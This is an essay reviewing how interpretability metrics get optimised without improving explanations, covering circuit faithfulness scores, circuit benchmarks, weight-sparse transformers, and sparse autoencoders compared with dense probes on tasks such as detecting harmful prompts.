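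In the third row, the circuit outperforms the model. Networks often contain components that make the right answer less likely, and a circuit that leaves them out favors the right answer more strongly than the full model does. Anyone who treats a higher score as better will choose this circuit over the one that scores 0.88, even though this circuit omits part of how the model reaches its answer.

### One circuit, many scores

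The second case happens in practice. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much the IOI circuit's score changes when researchers make other reasonable choices. They list six such choices, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, what value to replace them with, and whether to ablate at every token or only at particular ones. No two of the seven earlier papers they compared made the same combination of choices.

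The team that found the IOI circuit reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. (That version of the score doesn't subtract the empty value, so the first circuit in the table would get 2.7/3.0, or 90%.) The team replaced nodes with average activations at particular tokens. When Miller and colleagues replaced edges instead, the median prompt scored well over 100%. This troubled them because a test on edges at particular tokens best fits the IOI team's claims. Scores fell when they ablated at every token, and also when they used activations from single corrupted prompts instead of averages, though the second drop was statistically clear only for nodes. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%. The order of the names in the sentence also affected the score.

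The score also depends on whether researchers average or divide first. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3.5 and 0.5. Averaging across prompts first and then dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.0/2.05, or 98%. Dividing first and then averaging gives (87.5% + 500%)/2, or 294%. Miller and colleagues found single prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to about 50 percentage points. A circuit can therefore average close to 100% by overshooting on some prompts and undershooting on others, without matching the model on many of them. Miller and colleagues ask researchers to report the worst case along with the average.

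Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny compiled network whose program they knew. At each position in a text, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each token. That edge belongs to the circuit if the test is setting it to zero, which destroys the position, but not if the test is swapping in its value from another text, which leaves the position intact. An earlier comparison had counted the edge as part of the true circuit but had run its search algorithms with swaps, and the algorithms seemed to make mistakes. Once Miller and colleagues used swaps both to define the true circuit and to run the search, and made every algorithm search over edges, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

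They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Zeroing activations in the IOI network tests for everything that leads to "Mary", including whatever decides that a name comes next. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences tests only for the part that picks the right name. A low score may therefore be an accurate result on a harder test, and two scores are comparable only if they come from the same test. Being able to choose the test also allows adversarial Goodhart, because a team could try many combinations of settings and report the highest score. The 87% does not seem to have been picked this way, since several easy changes would have raised it.

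### Higher scores without better explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised faithfulness scores on purpose while leaving the explanations alone. They worked on an older kind of explanation, which highlights the words that supposedly decided a text classifier's answer. Let c be the classifier's confidence in its answer on the whole text. Two common scores are

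comprehensiveness = c − (confidence after deleting the highlighted words),

sufficiency = (confidence on the highlighted words alone) − c.

The sum of the two can't exceed 1. Deleting and keeping words here corresponds to ablating and keeping components in circuits.

Hsia and colleagues wrapped the classifier with a second model that detects whether the input is an ordinary text, only the highlighted words, or a text with the highlighted words missing. The wrapper passes ordinary texts to the original classifier, so their answers and highlights stay the same. It outputs full confidence when given only the highlighted words and zero confidence when they are missing. On film reviews, with highlights taken from the model's attention, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Words highlighted at random got a combined score of 0.77 with the wrapper, compared with 0.37 for the best of three real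 methods without it.

The experiment shows where the scores are weak, but not that published scores are inflated, since nobody would publish such a wrapper as an advance in interpretability. A review with a tenth of its words missing is unlike the reviews people write, so the classifier's behaviour on it can change without affecting ordinary use. Circuit scores have the same weakness, because a network with most of its activations replaced is in a state it never reaches on real text. A learned mask can exploit such states even though nobody intends to cheat.

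### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even without gaming the metric, a perfect faithfulness score may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit, and 85 reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the activations. They found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in all, most of them incompatible with each other.

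The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. None of the networks tested had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce it further. A search of only the last few layers of a larger network, which told handwritten zeros from ones, found 3,209 valid circuits.

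These are toy networks, and the test is lenient, since it runs each circuit by itself on simple inputs. A stricter test, such as one that requires a reason for leaving out each component, would probably exclude many of the circuits. But *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) cites later work that found the same problem in large language models, where structurally different circuits for the same task were all sparse and faithful. In one of these circuits, no single edge was indispensable.

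Méloux and colleagues accept that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants an explanation that predicts the model's behaviour or helps to control it, but it does matter to someone who wants to know what the network does. When several incompatible circuits have a perfect score, the score can't show which of them describes the network. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't resolve the ambiguity in their experiments either.

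Optimisation sometimes favours the wrong circuit. Anthropic's method for tracing circuits uses cross-layer transcoders, relatives of the SAE that stand in for part of the network and whose latents can write directly to every later layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) trained them on a toy model whose true circuit was known. The transcoders could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations, which matched the model's behaviour but hid how the model produced it.

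### A public leaderboard

The 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) removes much of the freedom that Miller and colleagues described by fixing the prompts, the corrupted prompts and the ablation, so that methods are tested under the same conditions. It has one track for circuits and another for methods that locate a particular variable in a model's activations. The circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question, on four models from GPT-2 Small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

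Entrants submit circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network, or a ranking of edges from which MIB builds them. MIB computes the faithfulness of each circuit on prompts that entrants can't see. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and 0 is best. A faithfulness of 1.24 therefore gives a better CPR but a worse CMD than a faithfulness of 1. MIB suggests CPR for finding the components that make a model good at a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including the parts that hurt its performance. A circuit that behaved just like the full model would get a CPR of about 1, while the highest in the published results is 3.20.

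*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used MIB. Three teams entered a total of eight methods in the circuit track.

- Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods. They averaged the edge scores from three versions of attribution patching, used attribution scores as the starting point for a learned mask, and then averaged all four. The four-way average got the best CPR, for example 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 Small, where the best baseline got 2.30.
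- Nikankin's team noticed that an edge's score can be positive on some samples of a task and negative on others. They discarded edges whose sign was unstable, reserved a share of the circuit for edges that help the right answer, and chose the rest by integer programming instead of simply taking the largest scores. Their entry was especially strong on CMD, with 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 Small.
- Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in their own *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* paper, scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. They also got 0.02 on GPT-2 Small but 0.57 on the same task in a Qwen model, where existing methods got as little as 0.01.

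The winning entries improved the search without explaining anything new about the models. Arad and colleagues credit ensembling and the removal of unstable edges, and say that the best method depends on the chosen metric. Brunello and colleagues report that their method recovers the known IOI circuit, which supports the method but adds nothing to what people know about GPT-2. The unstable signs come closest to a finding about the models, and the team used them as a filter. The competition was set up to reward improvements to the search, since neither score depends on knowing what a component does.

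Some of the gains were also small because the baselines had little room to improve. On IOI, existing methods already had a CMD between 0.01 and 0.04 on all four models. The gains didn't always carry over. On multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, Nikankin's team got a CMD of 0.45, worse than the 0.09 from plain attribution patching. Three teams are too few to show that a leaderboard diverts researchers from explaining models, and a better search tool may help someone explain one later.

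MIB also includes a check on its own scores. For networks from InterpBench, where Gupta and colleagues had planted the circuits, it measures how well each method recovers the planted one. The results for the baseline methods don't line up with the distances on IOI:

| Method of scoring edges | CMD on IOI in GPT-2 Small (0 is best) | Recovery of planted circuits (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.44 |
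| Attribution patching, average values | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching, corrupted prompts | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients on inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients on activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |

Both measures separate every method from random scoring. But one method, whose CMD is ten times that of the three methods tied for first place, recovers planted circuits better than two of them. Its CMD is high partly because MIB tests every circuit with corrupted prompts, while this method searched with averages. InterpBench is also an imperfect test, with peculiarities such as very small gradients. Still, a low CMD doesn't guarantee the right circuit, and the published results include no InterpBench scores for the competition entries.

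### Gao's case for stricter scores

Leo Gao proposes moving to stricter scores to address flaws like these, since every existing method still gets zero on the strictest. For circuits, the strict test he has in mind in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* is causal scrubbing, which has two requirements. First, any two values that the explanation treats as equivalent must be interchangeable. For example, if a neuron supposedly marks text inside double quotes, swapping its value for the one it has inside another double-quoted string must not change the model's answer. Second, any node that the explanation treats as irrelevant must be replaceable with any value it takes on ordinary text.

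His main example of progress towards this is the weight-sparse transformer. Gao and colleagues trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero (about 999 in every 1,000 in the sparsest models), so each neuron has only a few connections to trace. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they used a learned mask to find the smallest circuit that reached a set level of accuracy. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well.

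They replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over the whole training text. The IOI team had averaged over IOI-like sentences, which preserves whatever those sentences share, such as the fact that a name comes next. An average over all kinds of Python code preserves much less of this, so the circuit has to compute more itself. Before settling on this average, they had tried swapping activations between paired prompts, which made good scores much easier to get. But in a task about whether a variable held a set or a string, both prompts in a pair used the same variable name, so swapping left the name in place and the circuits omitted the part of the network that copies it. Here, averaging over the training text made good scores harder to get and gave a more complete circuit, which supports Gao's view.

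The team also used a circuit to predict a model's mistake. The model counted nested brackets by averaging a "bracket opened here" signal over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The circuit and the full model both made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. This is a strong worst-case test because the researchers used their explanation to choose the input. Each circuit they examined closely took about a day of work to understand.

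Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is still far from causal scrubbing. Their circuits meet the requirement for interchangeable values on only some tasks, and early tests that used real values instead of averages were much harder to pass. After finding a circuit, they rescale its final outputs to improve its accuracy, but they aren't sure this is principled. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way.

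### Testing the sparse circuits

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on simple English sentences. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, as Gao and colleagues had reported, and the circuits looked interpretable. Drori then used a learned mask to search for a circuit for an invented task, in which the right continuation of "when rita went to the woods," was "when" and the right continuation of "when leo went to the woods," was "is". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. That is more than the 10 or so nodes needed for the ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she", but it is still a very small circuit for a behaviour that the model doesn't have.

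Drori also tested circuits on inputs slightly different from those used to find them. The model had to continue sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". In the search prompts, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second. The full model was right on 81% of prompts in which both people had the same gender, so it must have been using the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target accuracy. Many of the resulting circuits relied on the second name and were wrong on nearly all the same-gender prompts. These circuits were small, readable and accurate on the search prompts, but they described a rule that the model did not use.

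The post also shows how Goodhart's law affected Drori's own research. Early on, Drori switched to setting ablated nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages. In hindsight, Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the circuit for choosing a pronoun would have needed about 100 nodes. Drori concludes that researchers should not simply push for better accuracy at smaller sizes. Using zeros also limits what the results imply about the original circuits, because Gao and colleagues used averages for those.

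They had argued that averages are unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because pushing a network into unusual states should hurt its performance far more often than it helps. That is reasonable when somebody picks the nodes without looking at the score, but a learned mask is optimized directly for the score. Even in a network of only 1,000 nodes, there are about 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 to keep, and training favors the rare choices that happen to help. A commenter on Drori's post described how removing many nodes that matter can still give the right answer if their effects cancel, and how the search can select exactly the sets that cancel.

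The commenter proposed an adversarial test. The researcher chooses which nodes to keep, and an algorithm chooses which of the others to ablate to make the circuit perform as badly as possible. A circuit that relies on cancellations should fail, because the algorithm can ablate one half of a cancelling pair and leave the other running. The algorithm needs limits, since it could break a true circuit by exploiting random noise. The commenter's group makes it choose one set of ablations for a whole batch of prompts, and already uses the method in its work on splitting a network's weights into simple parts.

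Another way to avoid the problem is to drop the learned mask. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests single weights instead of circuits. An automatic procedure removes one weight, records where in a large body of text the removal matters, proposes an explanation, and measures how much of the weight's effect the explanation accounts for. It could explain about 15% of the nonzero weights in a model from Gao and colleagues and 9.6% in one of Drori's sparse models, compared with 1.5% in Drori's dense model and 0.4% in the small Pythia model. So sparse models keep their advantage on a test whose scores mask training could not have inflated, although most of their nonzero weights remain unexplained.

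## Sparse autoencoders: reconstruction scores against task results

SAE research is the best-documented case in interpretability of an internal score being compared with task metrics. In 2024 researchers competed to build SAEs that reconstructed activations more accurately with fewer active latents. By early 2025 several groups had compared these SAEs with simpler methods on downstream tasks, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its plans partly because of the results.

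### The competition of 2024

Anyone who trains an SAE has to trade accuracy against sparsity. The original training method minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ),

where x̂ is the reconstruction of the activation x, the a's are the strengths of the latents, and λ is a number the researcher chooses. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Researchers therefore trained SAEs at many settings and plotted reconstruction against L0, the average number of latents active on a token. If a new method's curve was better at every L0, they called it a Pareto improvement, meaning that it gained on one measure without losing on the other.

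A common measure of reconstruction is the loss recovered. Researchers replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, let the model continue, and measure how badly it predicts the next token:

loss recovered = (H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H).

H is the model's ordinary prediction loss, H* is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and H₀ is its loss when the activations are set to zero. If these are 2.5, 3.0 and 12.5, the SAE recovers (12.5 − 3.0)/(12.5 − 2.5), or 95%, of the loss. The score is this high only because zeroing the activations ruins the model. If the losses are in nats, the rise from 2.5 to 3.0 leaves the model as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens instead of 12.

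In April 2024, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues presented a Pareto improvement in reconstruction and sparsity in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and other designs followed within months. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) observe in *SAEBench* that most of this work mainly checked whether reconstruction improved at a given sparsity. They also point out that competing on these measures could in theory lead to an SAE with an unlimited dictionary and one latent for every possible activation, which would give a perfect reconstruction with an L0 of 1 and explain nothing.

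### Anthropic's tanh penalty

The λ term has a side effect called shrinkage. It pushes down the strength of every latent, including those that clearly belong in the sum, so the reconstruction comes out too small. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an attempt to fix this by replacing each latent's penalty with

(A/B) · tanh(Ba),

where a is the latent's strength and A and B are constants. The slope of this function is A when the latent is barely active and falls to 1% of A by the time Ba reaches 3. Weak latents therefore face the old pressure towards zero, while strong ones face almost none.

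The new SAEs were a Pareto improvement in L0 and loss recovered, often by a wide margin, but the team found their latents much harder to interpret. The team traced the problem to latents that were active very often, in the worst cases on more than 10% of tokens. Changing constants and parts of the architecture didn't help, and the team shelved the method. Olah and Jermyn cited this study when they admitted they had been misled by summary statistics.

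L0 did not reveal the problem because it is an average. Suppose an SAE has 10,000 latents and an L0 of 50. Every latent might be active on 0.5% of tokens, or 100 latents might be active on 40% of tokens each and the other 9,900 on about 0.1%. In the second case, four-fifths of the latents active on a typical token come from the same 100, so someone trying to read the SAE would mostly see latents that respond to a large share of tokens. These frequent latents raise the reconstruction score without making the SAE more readable, which is causal Goodhart.

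Anthropic's researchers caught this by reading the latents, as Olah and Jermyn recommend, and not through a downstream task. Other researchers did not always read them. In a comment about a modified penalty that DeepMind had tried, Rajamanoharan reported a decent gain in loss recovered and added, "We didn't evaluate interpretability though."

The problem also occurred without the tanh penalty. In 2025 DeepMind's team found apparently uninterpretable latents that fired frequently in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, and largely removed them by penalising frequency directly. This made reconstruction slightly worse, so the modified SAE would have done worse in the 2024 competition. A reader objected that the frequent latents might reflect something real in the model, so removing them could raise interpretability scores while making the SAE less accurate. The team thought this was quite plausible.

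### Harmful requests in unfamiliar jailbreaks

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reported a test of SAEs on detecting prompts with harmful intent. They expected harmful intent to be a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, so a probe limited to a few SAE latents would have to rely on those concepts. A dense probe, which uses the whole activation vector, could also learn accidental patterns in the training prompts. The team therefore thought the sparse probe might do worse than the dense probe on familiar kinds of prompt but better on unfamiliar ones.

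The probes were trained on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's activations for 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, such as role-play instructions. Other prompts contained harmful text but made an innocent request, such as asking how many words the text had. A test set of 3,850 prompts came from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent requests that were not in the training data.

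The dense probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, so it almost always scored a harmful prompt higher than a harmless one. Probes on a single latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Retraining the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

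On familiar test prompts, dense probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions scored about 0.002 AUROC lower than probes trained on the original activations. On unfamiliar prompts, they scored 0.048 lower. An SAE can therefore preserve nearly everything a detector needs on ordinary data and still lose information that matters when the data changes. An average reconstruction score would do little to reveal this loss.

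The test disadvantaged the SAEs in two ways. The dense probe was almost perfect, so the SAEs could at best have tied with it. The team had also used SAE latents to clean the data. One of the best latents for separating the two original datasets responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. Removing such differences presumably helped the dense probe, which might otherwise have learned them. The team thought it could probably have found these differences without SAEs, given more time.

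### Early wins and stronger baselines

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader test on 113 classification datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines and ungrammatical sentences. They looked for conditions in which a dense probe should struggle, and chose four:

- very little training data, down to two examples
- classes of very unequal size
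- wrong labels on up to half of the training examples
- test prompts that differ from the training prompts, for example because they are in another language.

The first two conditions simulate a practitioner with several tools, who trains five standard kinds of classifier on the activations, picks the one that does best on validation data, and records its score on test data. The practitioner then repeats this with SAE probes added to the options, and the difference between the two test scores is what SAEs contribute. Picking the best of many SAE probes by their test scores would have favored lucky results, which is regressional Goodhart.

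SAE probes did not meaningfully improve results in any of the four conditions, and they often did worse than logistic regression when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. One latent seemed to detect the phrase "living room" and had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences. This fell to 0.64 on French translations because the latent did not respond to the French phrase. Its label was accurate for English but misleading about how far the latent would generalise.

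Kantamneni and colleagues also describe several apparent successes that disappeared when they improved the baselines. An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that took each latent's highest value over the whole prompt, instead of reading only the last token. They tried this too:

| Comparison | Share of datasets on which SAE probes won |
|---|---|
| Both methods read only the last token | 2.2% |
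| SAE probes use the whole prompt, baselines only the last token | 19.6% |
| Both methods can use the whole prompt | 8.7% |

A researcher who stopped at the second row could have reported a ninefold increase in the win rate, but most of that increase came from giving the SAEs more of the prompt.

SAEs also seemed good at finding errors in datasets. One latent responded to ungrammatical sentences that a standard grammar dataset labelled as correct, and a panel of language models judged about 25% of that dataset's labels to be wrong. But logistic regression identified the same kind of sentence. Another latent revealed that machine-written texts in one dataset tended to end with a full stop and human ones with a space. The researchers also found this by checking which tokens most activated a logistic regression classifier. The single grammar latent was still considerably more accurate than logistic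 regression on the mislabelled grammar examples, since logistic regression had learned from those labels.

### Whether better reconstruction carries over

Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Reconstruction improved over that period, but probing performance rose only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant.

Karvonen and colleagues made the same comparison on a larger scale. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures, including loss recovered, explanation scores and probing with a few latents. Another measure, RAVEL, tests whether changing some latents can make a model place Paris in Japan while still answering that Parisians speak French. There is also a measure of absorption, in which a narrow latent fires in place of a broader one because one active latent is sparser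 than two.

Matryoshka SAEs had the largest gap between reconstruction scores and task results. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct activations from small parts of its dictionary as well as from the whole, which encourages it to keep latents for broad concepts. Among SAEs with an L0 below 100, it ranked fifth of seven on reconstruction, but it did best on five of the eight measures in the usual range of sparsity. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and explanation scores for every design but made absorption worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Researchers who chose designs by reconstruction alone would have passed over the one that best kept concepts separate.

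The original SAE design was the worst at reconstruction and also trailed the others on most measures. Reconstruction scores were still useful for identifying a poor SAE, but not for choosing the best of several good ones. Imperfect proxies usually behave this way once people have optimised them for a while.

The scores that replaced it have problems too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six SAEBench metrics, partly by training SAEs on artificial activations whose true features were known. Two of them, which measure how cleanly researchers can remove a concept by switching off latents, failed badly. One ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones. Scores on the other got worse as training continued if the test switched off 50 or more latents. Matryoshka's five wins include both of these metrics, so its advantage is less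 certain than it first appeared, though it also led on absorption, RAVEL and probing.

Chanin then trained four similar SAE designs from three random starting points each. Only seven of 34 scores could reliably distinguish the designs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Researchers making small improvements therefore have a practical reason to return to reconstruction scores, which are precise enough to show a small gain whether or not it matters.

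### Comparison with partly random SAEs

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) extended the use of random controls to SAEs. The paper first built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE on them with the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. In the more realistic version of the test, where some features were much more common than others, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, while TopK recovered 43%. The features the SAEs recovered were almost exclusively the most common ones.

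The team also trained SAEs on a real model with some parts held at or near random values. In one version, the dictionary's directions were completely random. In another, training could adjust each direction, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point. The results came close to those of ordinary SAEs:

| Score | Ordinary SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
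| Explanation score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| RAVEL | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The second version is less random than it sounds. A cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting point. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so these SAEs could still learn a good deal in training. With completely random directions, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the RAVEL score to about 0.6.

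Probing scores did not show the same fall. At one sparsity setting, SAEs with random directions scored 0.70, the same as ordinary ones. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance, so choosing the best one inflates the score. This makes single-latent probing weaker evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts, and the task metric fails in much the same way as the explanation score. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not a judgment on SAEs.

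### DeepMind's decision and Marks's objection

In their March 2025 post, Smith and colleagues said they would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority and explore other subjects, such as comparing models and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. They kept SAEs as a tool, particularly for investigating mysterious behaviour, but thought SAEs were unlikely to transform the field and researchers had probably invested too much in them. They advised researchers still working on SAEs to spend much less effort on the reconstruction–sparsity trade-off and more on what limits SAEs' performance on tasks.

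The team based this decision on more than the probing result. Other groups had reported similar failures when using SAEs to remove knowledge from models and to steer them. SAEs also had known flaws such as absorption, and most of the successes with clear baselines came from rather contrived settings. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a great advance, good uses for them would have been easier to find.

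Marks thought the probing experiments were valuable but disagreed about what they tested. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a probe restricted to a few of its latents might not generalise much better than a dense probe. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which is not really a claim about SAEs. He thought a fairer test would let a person read the latents and choose which ones the classifier may use, because the result would then depend partly on human understanding.

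Marks drew two conclusions from cases in which a simple baseline does as well as an SAE. First, the task was easier than people thought, so success on it is weaker evidence for SAEs. Second, interpretability can beat baselines on fewer tasks than people thought, so interpretability as a whole matters less. How much weight each conclusion deserves depends on the baseline. When a search engine did well in Anthropic's auditing game, he mostly drew the second conclusion, because searching the training data involves no interpretability. When people examined probes and found the same dataset flaws that SAEs had revealed, some of the credit moved from SAEs to probes, which are also an interpretability method.

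A member of the DeepMind team replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if probes can do it and SAEs can't. The team member would have accepted a small gap but took a large one to mean that the SAEs had missed the right concept, either because the SAEs were poor or because the model has no such concept.

The probing test can't distinguish between those two possibilities, which have very different implications. A reader of the post compared this to a general commanding foreign troops whose idea of honour differs slightly from the general's own. Knowing the troops' idea would help the general predict what they will do, but not get them to fight by the general's standard. Similarly, an SAE that had found the model's own version of "harmful" could score worse than a probe trained on people's labels and still explain the model better. The reader suggested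 testing whether SAEs help predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading part of it.

Smith and colleagues were similarly unsure, by the end, whether even an ideal SAE should beat dense probes on unfamiliar data, and Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that the model's true features might offer only a mild advantage. Chanin's results on artificial data partly address Marks's doubts. When probes had to detect combinations of known features, SAEs that had recovered the true features more accurately usually got higher probing scores, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87. Probing can therefore help researchers choose between SAEs. But the negative results came from comparing SAEs with dense probes, and this evidence does not show how a perfect SAE would do in that comparison.

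The evidence against using reconstruction as the main target is therefore stronger than the evidence against SAEs. In the tanh episode, SAEBench and the artificial data, reconstruction scores rose or held steady while something researchers cared about got worse or varied widely. The probing results are good evidence that a company building a detector should use a dense probe, but weaker evidence about whether SAEs help people understand a model.

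### SAE research in late 2026

Researchers still train and improve SAEs, but they now often rank them by task scores. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) compares its variants on RAVEL and the 113 probing datasets, averaging over five training runs. Task scores can also level off early in training. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), increasing the training data for SAEs on a small Pythia model from 5 million to 50 million tokens raised the loss recovered only from 97.2% to 97.7% and probing accuracy only from 0.719 to 0.730. The paper notes that SAEs with similar performance may not have learned the same features.

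Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in another October paper, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They propose that a model has basic features and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. They tested this on two large embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. Many features of the small SAEs reappeared in all the larger ones, contrary to the common view that features split and change as SAEs grow. Korznikov and colleagues also found that SAEs learn common features first, but they treated the missing rare ones as a failure. This theory implies that larger SAEs would recover more of them.

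SAEs have also beaten baselines in some cases. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares methods of matching items across formal languages. Matching by SAE latents beat matching by dense activations on all three pairs of languages for writing computer-checked proofs, by 0.03 to 0.30 on the paper's score. On most programming languages, the two methods scored about the same, and simple text comparison beat both.

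Some researchers now doubt that interpretability needs a learned dictionary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata criticises the use of increasingly sophisticated reconstruction objectives and argues that people can study a network's own neurons directly. Cammarata thinks the field misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output, whereas earlier work had mostly looked at what activates it.

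If this is right, the 2024 competition was partly about approximating something researchers could have read directly. The new work still has a scoring problem, however. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, evaluates its descriptions of neurons with detection and simulation, the same kinds of internal score that researchers have used for SAE latents.

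## Winning methods that are supervised learning on labels

In the probing tests by DeepMind and by Kantamneni and colleagues, SAE probes mostly lost to logistic regression, a standard statistical method that doesn't require understanding what the model is doing. If *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* is right, ordinary machine learning should end up at the top of any task leaderboard, and a win there should be poor evidence that anyone understands the model better.

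### What each method gets

One can check whether interpretation contributed to a method's win by first listing the method's inputs, which may include labels, activations, and someone's judgement about what the activations mean. One can then ask whether the score would change if that judgement were replaced with nonsense, for example by shuffling the latents' descriptions. If it wouldn't, the interpretation contributed nothing.

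In the cyberattack detector example, a probe is trained on labelled requests and their activations. It works equally well whether or not anyone looks at its weights, so there is no interpretation to shuffle. Marks therefore treats a probe used only as a classifier as a baseline from outside interpretability, even though it reads activations. Such a probe becomes an interpretability tool when a researcher studies it to learn something, as Kantamneni and colleagues did to find a flaw in a dataset.

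A researcher can choose an SAE latent to detect requests for malware by reading the latents' descriptions or by testing the latents on labelled requests. In the first case, the researcher picks the latent described as responding to such requests, so shuffling the descriptions would lead to the wrong latent and the detector would fail. In the second, the researcher runs all 16,384 latents of a typical SAE on the labelled requests and keeps the one that separates them best. Shuffling the descriptions would not change this choice, because the method doesn't use them.

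Since 2¹⁴ = 16,384, picking one latent takes 14 yes-or-no decisions, and here the labels make all of them. That is much less learning than a dense probe does when it fits thousands of weights, but it is still supervised learning. It can also go wrong by chance. Suppose an irrelevant latent is active on a random half of all texts. It agrees with n labels by luck with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the expected number of latents that match every label by luck is

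16,384 / 2ⁿ.

With 14 labelled texts, we expect one latent to match the labels perfectly by chance. With 24, we expect about 0.001, so a perfect match is good evidence that the latent lines up with the label. But Korznikov and colleagues' random dictionaries show that a latent can line up with a concept even though the SAE learned nothing about it.

| Method | Uses labels for the concept | Uses a reading of the internals | Would nonsense readings change the score? |
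|---|---|---|---|
| Probe used as a classifier | Yes | No | No |
| Latent picked by labels | Yes | No | No |
| Latent picked by its description | No | Yes | Yes |
| Classifier from which a person removes irrelevant latents | Yes | Yes | Yes |

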